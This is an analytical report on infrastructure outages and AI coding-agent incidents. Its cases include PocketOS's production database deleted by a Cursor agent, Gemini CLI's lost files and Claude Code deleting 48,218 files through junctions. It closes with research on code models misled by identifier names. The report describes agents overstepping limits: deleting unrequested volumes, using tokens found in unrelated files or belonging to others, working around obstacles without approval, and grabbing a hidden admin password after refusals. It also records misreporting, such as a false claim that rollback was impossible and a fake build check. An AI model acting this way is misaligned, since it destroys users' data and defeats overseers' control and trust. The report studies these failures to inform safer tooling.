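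A reviewer could in principle have spotted the wrong call. Voice of the DBA's *Large PRs are Bad* (2023) argues that the longer a pull request is, the less likely reviewers are to read it carefully or catch small mistakes. That seems especially likely here, because the reviewer would have been reading a long series of mechanical replacements. Microsoft had also run the new version internally without trouble, but the wrong call had an effect only when there was a snapshot old enough to delete.

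According to WinBuzzer's *Major Microsoft Azure Outage in Brazil Caused by Typo* (2023), Microsoft corrected the job and wrote a test that deletes a snapshot from real Azure resources. It also began locking important resources to prevent accidental deletion and decided to keep future snapshots and production databases on separate servers. The locks and separate servers would help even if another wrong call got through.

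### Who should catch the mistake

In *How your open loop control planes are causing outages*, a talk at the reliability engineering conference SREcon 2024, Laura de Vesine argued that such failures are usually design faults. A control plane is the set of tools that engineers use to configure and operate their software. If someone causes an outage by using these tools wrongly, de Vesine says, the problem is the control plane and its interface, "not the operator".

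De Vesine suggests searching postmortems for statements that an engineer "accidentally" did something, that an action "unexpectedly resulted in" a change, or that someone intended one action "but instead" took another. Such wording indicates that the operator expected a different effect, and it is then useful to ask how the tools misled them.

One of the talk's examples resembles the mistakes that agents make with staging and production. The command-line tool for Kubernetes lets an engineer select a cluster once, then applies every later command to it without showing the selection each time. An engineer who had finished some work in a personal test cluster ran a command to reduce it to zero running copies, but the selected cluster was a production one. In another example, an engineer opened a menu on GitHub to see the options and accidentally picked a different one. The page's save button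 applied only to other settings, so the change took effect at once and turned off an automation feature for the whole company.

As a remedy, de Vesine proposes feedback at the moment of action. A prompt that repeats the user's request adds little, so it should report the effect, such as how many tables and rows a command is about to delete. Tools should ask only about unusually large or dangerous changes, to avoid tiring people with prompts. This matters because Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission prompt.

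The phrases are good evidence that someone was surprised, but weaker evidence of who was at fault. An engineer who carelessly misused an excellent tool would also write "accidentally". De Vesine offers the principle partly to keep postmortems free of blame, and it can do that without being true of every outage.

The opposing view is that people who can do great damage have a duty to check first. The SEC partly supported this view when it wrote that a "simple double-check" could have averted Knight's losses, though it faulted the firm for having no such procedure and did not blame the technician. The infrastructure company Cloudflare also assigned some responsibility to operators after an employee dealing with a phishing site disabled its whole R2 storage service in February 2025. Cloudflare (2025) attributed the incident to human error and insufficient safeguards, and a statement quoted by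 SC Media blamed system controls "first and foremost" but also operator training.

*Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) reports that the next month, engineers replacing R2's credentials "inadvertently" installed the new ones in the wrong environment. All attempts to write data to R2 failed for over an hour. The engineers had left out the option that names the environment, so the command used a default one. De Vesine would presumably call this an interface fault. Cloudflare's response included new automated tools and health checks, but *Password Rotation Error* (Cybersecurity News) reports that it also required two people to validate future credential changes.

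The three main cases support de Vesine more, at least on what to repair. Atlassian had a peer review, a staging test and a successful trial, and none of them exposed the wrong IDs. Microsoft's internal run did not reveal its bug either. Telling these engineers to check more carefully would have helped little unless someone had also told them what to look at. A warning that the script was about to delete 883 entire sites would have made the mistake obvious.

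A tool could have done the checking even at Knight, which is the best case for the other side because nobody checked the installation. De Vesine complains of release systems that accept an order to install new code but don't show whether it has reached the machines. A display of the version on each server would have shown Knight that seven servers had the new code and one had the old, and it would have worked every time without a second technician.

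Better feedback would have helped less in the Azure DevOps outage, at least on the day, because no operator was present to read a warning. Preventing the deletion required a realistic test beforehand or a lock that would block it regardless of the job's instructions.

### Judging agents by the same standard

We can't tell from these outages whether agents make such mistakes more often than people, because the outages are well known for their severity and nobody has counted the deletion scripts that ran correctly. But they do suggest that a fair way to judge an agent's error is to ask what a competent engineer would have done with the same information. An agent given Atlassian's script and list would probably have deleted the same 883 sites unless it looked up an ID first, and it would be wrong to treat that as a failure peculiar to AI.

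With an agent, less may happen before the command runs. Atlassian's deletion went through two teams and several checks, whereas an agent can think of a deletion and carry it out in a single turn of its loop. Checks are useful even though they failed at Atlassian, because a team that runs a trial can improve it, for example by drawing the first few IDs from the actual list, while an agent that goes straight to the full list has no trial to improve.

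Some of de Vesine's remedies should also work better than others for agents. GitHub makes users type a repository's name before deleting it, which forces a person to look at the name again, but an agent can copy the name without reconsidering the deletion. A count of the sites or rows that a command will delete is more useful because it may tell the agent something new. The API itself has to return the count, because an agent that calls an API directly never sees a warning in a web console. The agent in the PocketOS incident used the hosting company Railway's deletion API this way.

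De Vesine objects that telling people to always check something before a change is "asking humans to be better machines". A program can check a list of IDs and reject any that don't belong to an app, with the same reliability on every run. Instructing an agent in writing to make the same check is much weaker protection, because the agent may ignore the instruction.

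## PocketOS, 2026: an agent deletes a production database it took for staging

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent working on staging deleted PocketOS's production database with one request to Railway, which hosted it. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, unlike at Atlassian and Microsoft, where somebody had wanted to delete something. A misleading name can therefore explain only part of what went wrong.

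Most of the public evidence comes from PocketOS's founder and Railway, who disagree. The founder posted an account on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway published its own within days (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Neither account includes the agent's full log.

### Nine seconds

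The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging when it came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It found the token it needed for the deletion in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains for its services.

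The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume ID beginning with `3d2c42fb`. The request did not specify an environment, and the API did not require confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. That Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses no longer had any record of these renters. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

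On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* described the recovery as apparently complete. According to TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds*, Cooper helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in.

### What "staging" covered

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume through the API "would be scoped to staging only". It also said it had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared across environments and had not read Railway's documentation.

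This explanation fits how Railway organizes storage. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* (Abdelwahab) includes simplified code for deletions made through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. That code takes both a volume ID and an environment ID, but the agent's request had only a volume ID. If staging and production shared that ID, a request meant for the staging copy could have deleted the production copy too.

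Neither account establishes that PocketOS's environments shared a volume. The agent may have picked the ID of a volume that only production used. A read-only query would have helped either way, because the API can list a project's volumes and give details of each instance. The same guide warns that deleting a volume permanently removes it and "all its data".

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) argues instead that agents lack the human intuition that "production" and "staging" mean different things. But if the agent's reply is accurate, the agent relied too much on that difference, because it assumed that anything labeled "staging" was separate from production. Reminding an agent that production is important might help if it doesn't grasp the distinction, but an agent that trusts the label too much needs to see which environments a volume ID covers.

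Experimental evidence indicates that agents can act on production data when they mean to act on staging data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, had small language models do routine tasks on databases that held both production and staging data. One of the systems was Valkey, a data store that divides its data into numbered databases. Its `FLUSHDB` command empties whichever database the connection is using. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data.

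With default permissions, 57 Valkey trials ended in permanent loss of protected data. In 23 of them, the agent emptied production with a `FLUSHDB` command it meant for staging. As in the Railway request, nothing in the command identified the environment it would affect. The researchers acknowledge that the figure depends heavily on their choice to put production in database 0. Larger models might also do better. Still, the figure doesn't rely on an agent's account of its own reasons.

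### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane called the agent's reply a confession and presented it as the agent "on the record". The reply records what the model wrote after the deletion, but it is much less certain that it describes the cause.

A language model produces an explanation like any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. When the agent replied, the conversation presumably contained the command, its result and Crane's question. The reply opens with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently one of the agent's instructions, then describes the error as a guess. The model might have described the same deletion differently if its instructions had stressed something else, such as asking for approval.

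Some of the reply is easy to check. A log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and the conversation would show whether anyone requested a deletion. The agent's account of what it had guessed is harder to verify. Reasoning the model wrote before sending the request would be better evidence, because the model wouldn't yet have known the outcome. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs the incident from public reports, says the evidence would be stronger with linked records of the prompt, the agent's plan, its tool calls, the credentials and the backups.

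Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and risks, gives a specific reason for caution with this model. In one test, a tool returned a wrong answer to a math problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Researchers traced the internal computation behind this and found no sign of intentional deception. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and it gave that number instead of the tool's result.

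After the model wrote 491, however, its internal activity included features the researchers associated with deception. They concluded that the model later interpreted its own behavior as misleading, although the cause had been more innocent. Nobody had asked the model to explain itself, so this isn't a direct test of confessions, but it does show that this model can misread something it has just done.

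An agent's explanation of its actions can also make them seem more innocent than they were. Anthropic later reported that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Nobody has published such an analysis of the PocketOS deletion. The agent's reply cannot establish whether it sincerely misjudged the scope or internally represented the deletion as forbidden and went ahead anyway.

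Agents can also be wrong about the damage they cause. Kaya and colleagues recount that in July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. In their own experiments, agents gave no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused some. Most of those agents had run out of turns before reporting.

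### A token made for domains

PocketOS had created the token for domains, but it could also delete volumes. Crane says the company didn't know this and would never have stored the token if it had. The mismatch misled the people at PocketOS more clearly than it misled the agent, since nothing in the agent's reply suggests that it considered what the token was for.

Crane blamed Railway for this, writing that its tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens already existed and that PocketOS had created one with the widest scope available. Railway's *Public API* lists these options:

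| Credential | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access in all workspaces |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project |
| OAuth token | Whatever a user has agreed to share with an outside application |

The table contradicts Crane's claim about environments but partly supports the claim about operations. The first three types limit where a token works, but none restricts it to certain actions, such as changing domains. The lack of a limit on actions mattered most at PocketOS, because managing domains does not require permission to delete a database.

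Choosing a narrower token may not have been easy either. Abdelwahab conceded that the setup process didn't make the right scope obvious and that the "path of least resistance" led to excessive access. In a thread on Railway's help forum (builderbuilds123, in *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth*), a customer learned that project tokens work only with deployment commands in Railway's command-line tool and that other commands need a broader token. The thread doesn't mention domain commands, but if they followed the same rule, PocketOS could not have used a project token for this job. Another customer had not realized that account tokens and workspace tokens were different (jjao, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*).

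With a project token restricted to staging, the agent's request should have failed. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, the token would have had to work on production, and limiting it to that environment might not have protected the production database.

### Backups that went with the volume

Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane argued that such copies are snapshots and that calling them backups is misleading. Many people would expect a backup to survive the deletion of the original. Railway's copies help if someone damages the data inside a volume, for example with a faulty update, but not if the volume itself is deleted.

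An earlier customer, tlonny, had worried about this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The customer often wiped volumes in test environments and feared accidentally wiping a production volume and losing its backups too. Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to prevent it.

Abdelwahab's account of the backups is more reassuring than Crane's. The API call had deleted the records of the backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of customers' data at another location, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Kaya and colleagues report that the PocketOS data was restored from the provider's own backups.

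Crane still had good reason to fear that the data was gone. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had used `volumeDelete` to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the one with the production data (antjanlaban, in *Postgress volume lost*). When the customer asked whether Railway had any backup in its own infrastructure, a Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway says it keeps those for events such as hardware failures, so a customer cannot count on them after an accidental deletion.

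### Two meanings of "delete"

The same employee explained that a volume deleted in the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but that the API did not provide this recovery period. Railway therefore used "delete" for two different operations.

Railway's *Changelog #0252* (August 2025) introduced the 48-hour period and listed choosing the wrong environment among the mistakes it was meant to address. It said that a deleted volume "won't vanish instantly" and did not mention an exception for the API. However, the code that Abdelwahab published deleted a volume immediately unless the request included an instruction to delay. The API guide accurately warned that deletion was permanent, but someone who had read only the announcement could reasonably have expected time to recover a deleted volume.

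Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so a 48-hour recovery window would have left plenty of time to undo it. There is no evidence that the agent expected such a window.

### What Railway changed

By May 1, Railway had made the API hold deleted volumes for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. This suits agents better than a warning would, because it works even if the agent reads nothing. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as approval by text message. That would have stopped the deletion before it took the service down, but it would also have delayed automated deployment systems, which use the API without a person present. The 48-hour hold lets those systems run as before.

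Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, so they no longer disappear at the same moment as the volume. They still offer less protection than the word "backup" suggests. Railway's newer guide for the Postgres database says that backups don't protect against deleting the volume, and recommends "logical dumps", which are exports of the database's contents.

The 48-hour period doesn't cover every way of losing a volume's data. On May 7 a customer accidentally replaced a production volume and asked for help (muckenhammer-create, in *Production Data Loss*). The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped the volume instead. An agent that knows Railway's deletions are reversible could easily assume that wiping is reversible too.

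Soft deletion has also made the word "deleted" less accurate. Later in 2026, a customer deleted a volume that was no longer attached to any service (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The command-line tool reported success, but the volume still appeared in the list because Railway was keeping it for 48 hours. The customer wrongly concluded that the deletion had failed and tried several other methods, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service. The customer later suggested the message "queued for deletion — retained for 48h".

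This was harmless, but an agent might react to the same message by trying something more destructive. Another customer tried six ways to delete a volume without success, then asked Railway to remove it by hand and not to touch a second volume called `postgres-volume` (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*). An agent trying one method after another would have several chances to pick the wrong volume.

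Railway did less about token scope. Abdelwahab promised to make each token's access clearer, and Railway now advises users in its authentication instructions to choose "the narrowest token that does the job". That should help people who read the advice, but the table of tokens in those instructions still lists none limited to changing domains.

Railway recommends connecting agents through its MCP server. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. Users log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that don't stay on the user's disk. This would make an agent less likely to find a powerful token in an unrelated file. But staging and production can be environments in the same project, so choosing a project may not separate them. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's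 predefined tools make it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong, since an agent can use an approved tool on the wrong resource.

### How much the name explains

Even if the deletion had affected only staging, as the agent said it had assumed it would, PocketOS would have lost a volume that nobody had asked the agent to delete, though its customers would probably never have noticed. If the agent's account is right, the misleading label explains why the damage reached production, but not why the agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a volume, or why it used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

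Anthropic had seen similar behavior before the incident, during internal use of Claude Opus 4.6, in two cases that better names would not have prevented. In one, the model needed to log in to GitHub and, instead of asking the user, found and used a token that it knew belonged to someone else. In the other, it set a variable whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED` so that it could use an internal tool in an unsupported way.

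According to the same system card, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor in more than a hundred simulated coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes. It was more likely to check conditions first and to warn users about data loss. The PocketOS deletion therefore wasn't typical of how the model behaved in those tests. But in tests where it operated graphical programs, it often worked around obstacles without approval, even when its instructions discouraged this.

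The agent's instructions at PocketOS did not stop it either. One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so that rule did not literally apply, though the rule against guessing did apply if the agent really guessed. Crane concluded that written instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to come from the API and its tokens.

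If the token had been limited to managing domains, the request would have failed whatever the agent believed about staging. Experiments by Kaya and colleagues support this kind of limit, with some qualifications. When the researchers removed agents' permission to empty whole databases on Valkey and to use other powerful commands, the agents no longer permanently destroyed any of the original data. On four other database systems, similar restrictions made almost no difference to the original data, partly because the agents could still delete individual rows. Removing a permission is safe only if the job doesn't need it, but managing domains clearly doesn't require deleting volumes.

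An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to get access. The researchers had hidden an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. Agents with restricted permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database refused a request. This was rare because few agents came across the password, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. If PocketOS had restricted the domain token but left a more powerful one in another file, the agent might have found that one instead.

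The token's excessive permissions and the immediate deletion therefore explain more of the loss than the word "staging" does. Either a narrower token or a 48-hour delay would probably have prevented the lasting damage, even if the same agent had made the same mistake. Kaya and colleagues point out that the data survived here, in the Replit case and in the DataTalks.Club deletion two months earlier because of a layer that the agent could not reach.

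Another developer was less fortunate in July 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

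## Two file deletions: a "move" that overwrote and a copy that pointed to the originals

Coding agents also work on people's own computers, where there may be no hosting company with a spare copy, as there was for PocketOS. Two incidents on Windows machines became well known as cases of an agent destroying a user's files. In July 2025 Google's Gemini CLI supposedly overwrote a product manager's files while moving them, although they seem to have turned up later. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files while clearing out an old test copy.

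### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying it out as a "curious product manager", not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the existing files to `anuraag_xyz project`.

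The agent replied that it could not rename a folder while inside it. It decided to create the new folder first, with `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, and then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. Here `..` means the folder above the current one, and `*` means every file. Afterwards the agent could not find the new folder. When Gupta asked it to undo the move, it failed and said, "I have lost your data."

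Gupta published an analysis a few days later. According to the summary in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), `mkdir` had failed and the agent did not detect the failure. Because the destination folder did not exist, Windows renamed each file to `anuraag_xyz project`, and each one overwrote the last.

Windows can do this to files that a script moves one at a time. Suppose a folder contains `budget.xlsx`, `letter.docx` and `photo.jpg`, and a script moves them to `..\archive`, which does not exist:

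| Command | What `archive` is afterwards |
|---|---|
| `move budget.xlsx ..\archive` | A file containing the budget |
| `move letter.docx ..\archive` | A file containing the letter; the budget is gone |
| `move photo.jpg ..\archive` | A file containing the photo; the letter is gone too |

If `archive` had been a folder, the same three commands would have put all three files safely inside it. The word "move" therefore covers two operations, and Windows performs one or the other depending on whether a folder of that name exists. The same is true of the Linux command `mv`.

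### Why the overwriting story is probably wrong

Gupta had admitted to "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and said AI had helped write the analysis. Programmers on the forum Hacker News, whose discussion the site frontpage reproduces, soon found problems with the analysis.

The agent had used one command with an asterisk, not a series of separate moves. Two users wrote that Windows rejects such a command when the destination is missing, with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third wrote that Windows creates the missing folder. These accounts conflict, but neither involves overwriting files. `move` also normally asks before it replaces an existing file, unless it runs from a batch file (a saved list of commands). Overwriting should also have left one file named `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop, but there was none.

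The final comment in the discussion quotes a later GitHub message in which Gupta reported that a deeper search had found the files in the root of the C: drive. Gupta apologized for the alarm and said the explanations from Gemini and Claude "really sent me down a bad rabbit hole". Gupta still considered the bug real but much less severe. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the technical objections, and it is hard to see why anyone would invent it.

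The correction did not spread widely. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a permanent deletion and lists WinBuzzer's article as its only report. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) also records irreversible loss. A count of agent deletions based on these databases will probably include one that never happened.

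Nobody has explained how the files reached the C: drive. One Hacker News user guessed that `mkdir` succeeded but that `..` led somewhere other than the desktop, because of how Gemini CLI ran its commands. That could account for the files' location, but it would also have to explain why `*` in the same command matched files in the right folder while `..` pointed to the wrong place.

The agent said its commands had sent the files to "an unknown location", which seems to be true, but it also declared them lost without searching the rest of the disk. It was too pessimistic about the damage, like the Replit agent that wrongly ruled out a rollback.

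### Checking the result of the previous step

Even if no file was lost, the agent made a mistake: it moved someone's files without confirming that the destination was ready. One read-only command, run after `mkdir` and before `move`, would probably have exposed the problem:

`dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

If the folder did not exist, Windows would have displayed "File Not Found". If `mkdir` had created it in an unexpected place, the top of the listing would have shown its full path. The listing command changes nothing, but some commands that sound diagnostic do make changes.

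Some checks are quicker but catch less. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero normally means success. Joining two commands with `&&` makes Windows run the second only if the first succeeded, so the agent could have made the move depend on `mkdir` without taking another turn. This would not have caught a folder created in the wrong place.

The agent could also have ended the destination with a backslash, so that it could only mean a folder. When a Hacker News user tried moving a file to a missing folder this way, Windows gave a path-not-found error and moved nothing. In the invented example, `..\archive\` would have kept the budget and the letter from being overwritten.

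Checking is harder if the agent can't see the result. Gemini CLI told Gupta that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, yet it had just sent files there. An agent with this restriction should keep the new folder inside the project, where it can check the files. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta had asked for a subfolder, although the wording of the request leaves this open.

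The software around the model can also hide a failure. One user in the discussion on frontpage had seen coding tools that did not report to the model whether a terminal command had failed. Another described an agent that could not get a program to run properly, so as a "build verification" it ran a command that printed "Built successfully". This check was worthless because the command would have printed the same message whether or not the build had worked.

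### Claude Code clears out a "mirror"

The 2026 incident began with a more careful request. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the developer wanted Claude Code to repair a set of programs for analyzing historical options data. The developer told it to copy the files it needed, test its changes on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror".

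Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something") that the agent found the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The new script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. The developer identified the other 48,218, or 87%, as files from the live project.

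The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links from one folder to another. A junction looks like an ordinary folder, and programs can open files through it, but the files are stored elsewhere. Many of the mirror's folders therefore held no copies and instead linked to the originals that the agent had been told not to touch.

Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction to `C:\options\prices`. A simple cleanup script deletes every file in `mirror`, then enters each subfolder and does the same there. When it deletes `2019.csv` from `mirror\prices`, it deletes `C:\options\prices\2019.csv`. A safer script checks whether each folder is a link before entering it, and if so, removes only the link. According to the developer's analysis, Claude Code's script left the 614 junctions in place and emptied the folders they pointed to.

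The deletion also reached `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history. According to 24 Канал, Git's index survived and still listed thousands of file names, but the saved contents were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read its message.

### How a listing reveals a junction

The ordinary Windows `dir` command marks junctions and shows where they lead. In the invented example, part of its output would look like this:

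```
<DIR>          reports
<JUNCTION>     prices [C:\options\prices]
```

`dir /b` prints only names, so `reports` and `prices` look alike. Plain `dir` lists just one folder, and some of the 614 junctions may have been several levels down. The read-only command `dir /al /s mirror` would have exposed the error, because it lists only links and searches subfolders too. Even a single link into the live project would have been a reason not to run the script.

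Other warnings would have been less useful here. A tool that reported how many files it was about to delete, as de Vesine recommends for dangerous commands, would have shown about 55,000, roughly what anyone would expect for a full copy of a project with at least 48,000 files. Reading the list of files might not have helped either, because a script that reaches the originals through junctions can record every path as starting with `mirror\`.

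Claude Code's script was not the first program to make this mistake. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-21420* describes how Windows' own Disk Cleanup tool, before a security patch, could follow a junction and delete the files behind it. An attacker could plant the junction in a folder due for cleaning. cc-safe-setup, a guide to using Claude Code more safely, lists another case involving the agent, in which a project subfolder was a junction to the user's home directory. Claude Code followed it and deleted the whole directory.

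### How good the evidence is

The account of the 48,000-file deletion rests on one person's Reddit post. On September 25, 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* already described that post as deleted. Later reports, including Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) and the Ukrainian coverage based on it, add detail but don't independently confirm the account. Antipov notes that no outsider has verified the scale of the loss.

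These files seem less likely to turn up than those in the Gemini case. Gupta inferred the loss because files were not where they should have been, whereas this developer had a log from a script written to delete files. The mechanism is also well understood and doesn't depend on a disputed account of how a Windows command behaves. But the number of files lost from each place is the developer's own calculation, and the press accounts don't establish who put the junctions in the mirror. If the agent had created them earlier in the job, its failure to check for them would be harder to excuse.

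### What the names explain

The two agents needed different checks. Claude Code needed to find out what the folders were before it started deleting. It could have examined the result of every deletion and found nothing wrong, because each command did remove the file at the path it was given. Gemini CLI needed to check what `mkdir` had done, because its destination was supposed to be a new folder and there was nothing to inspect until the command had run.

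Misleading names explain little of the Gemini incident. If the overwriting story were true, the double meaning of "move" would explain why a missing folder led to lost files, but not why the agent failed to notice that the folder was missing. If Gupta's files went to the wrong place instead, "move" described what happened accurately. In that case, `..` may have misled the agent, since its meaning depends on where a command runs, much as the effect of `FLUSHDB` depends on which database is selected. Without an explanation of how the files reached the C: drive, this is speculation.

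The word "mirror" explains more of this deletion. Deleting the mirror would have been harmless if everything in it had been a copy. The junctions were also misleading, since each looked like a folder with its own contents. Replacing the old mirror was a reasonable way to do what the developer had asked, whereas at PocketOS the agent deleted a volume when nobody had asked for a deletion.

Still, the agent may never have reasoned about the word. Simple cleanup scripts often don't check for links, and the agent might have written the same code for a folder called `mirror-with-links`. The agent's reasoning before it wrote the script would help settle this, but the published accounts don't include it.

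The script's access to the originals was a separate problem from the names. It was able to erase the originals, which the developer had put off limits only in the instructions. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but according to Antipov it does not work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. If the agent's access to the originals had been read-only, the script would have followed the same 614 links but failed to delete anything behind them. With a current copy on another machine, the developer could have restored the project after the deletion.

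## Experiments that change the names in program code

To test how names affect a language model, researchers change only the names in a program and confirm that it still gives the same results. They then ask the model what the program does and compare its answers with those for the original. Nobody can do the same for the deletion of the 48,000 files, by rerunning it with a folder called `mirror-with-links` to find out whether the word "mirror" mattered. The code experiments give the best-controlled evidence that models read meaning from names, although they use short programs, not live systems.

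### One function under three names

This Python function adds up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
    x = 0
    for p in prices: x = x + p
    return x
```

The first line could also be `def f(prices):` or `def largest(prices):`. The function returns 12 for the prices 3, 5 and 4 under all three names. A model that predicts 5 for `largest` has relied on the name instead of the addition two lines below it.

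Researchers need all three versions to separate two effects a name can have on the model. Any drop in accuracy from `total` to `f` comes from losing a useful hint, and any further drop from `f` to `largest` comes from the false name itself.

### Summaries and predicted outputs

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on two collections of Python programs. The programs in ClassEval use long, descriptive names, like those in ordinary business software. The programs in LiveCodeBench are solutions to contest problems and mostly use names of one or two letters.

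In one task the models summarized the code, and GPT-4o graded the summaries against a reference. When the researchers removed the meaningful names from ClassEval, GPT-4o's own score for summaries of whole programs fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3's score fell least, from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper game when the code contained names like `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, but without them it could only describe, line by line, how the code updated a grid. Scores on the contest programs changed less, presumably because those programs had few informative names to remove. Llama's score rose slightly, and the others fell by less than six points.

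Counting all of this against the models would be unfair, because a summary should explain what a program is for, and programmers often record that only in the names. A person who had never seen the Minesweeper code would also find it harder to recognize without the names.

A drop in accuracy at predicting a program's output is stronger evidence that the model was relying on the names instead of working through the code. The code and the input fully determine the output, so renaming removes nothing the model needs.

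For this task the researchers chose programs with many branches, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. They renamed all the identifiers in four ways. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the four models.

| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
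| Lookalikes, such as `11111111` | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| False names, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average, so the models were using names in a task that doesn't require them. Lookalike names did the most harm, perhaps because it is hard to tell one long row of ones from another, a difficulty that has little to do with meaning. False names did less harm, and on the contest programs the models did better with them than with placeholders. The samples are also small, so a loss of four points on 37 programs amounts to one or two programs.

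Memorization may explain some of the drop, because these programs were public and a model could have seen their outputs in training. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the old, published output. GPT-4o did this for 13 contest programs with the original names, five with lookalike names and two with false names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were nine, five and three, while DeepSeek V3 never did it on the contest programs. Familiar names apparently helped some models recall an answer instead of computing one. A model may similarly recall a warning about `system:authenticated` without working out who belongs to the group.

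### When the answer follows the false name

*When Names Disappear* shows that models rely on names, but it is weak evidence that a false name is worse than a meaningless one. A better test would be whether wrong answers shift toward what the false name suggests.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in each program with names from a different, randomly chosen program. They then offered the model two descriptions, one of what the code did and one of the program that the names came from.

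| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

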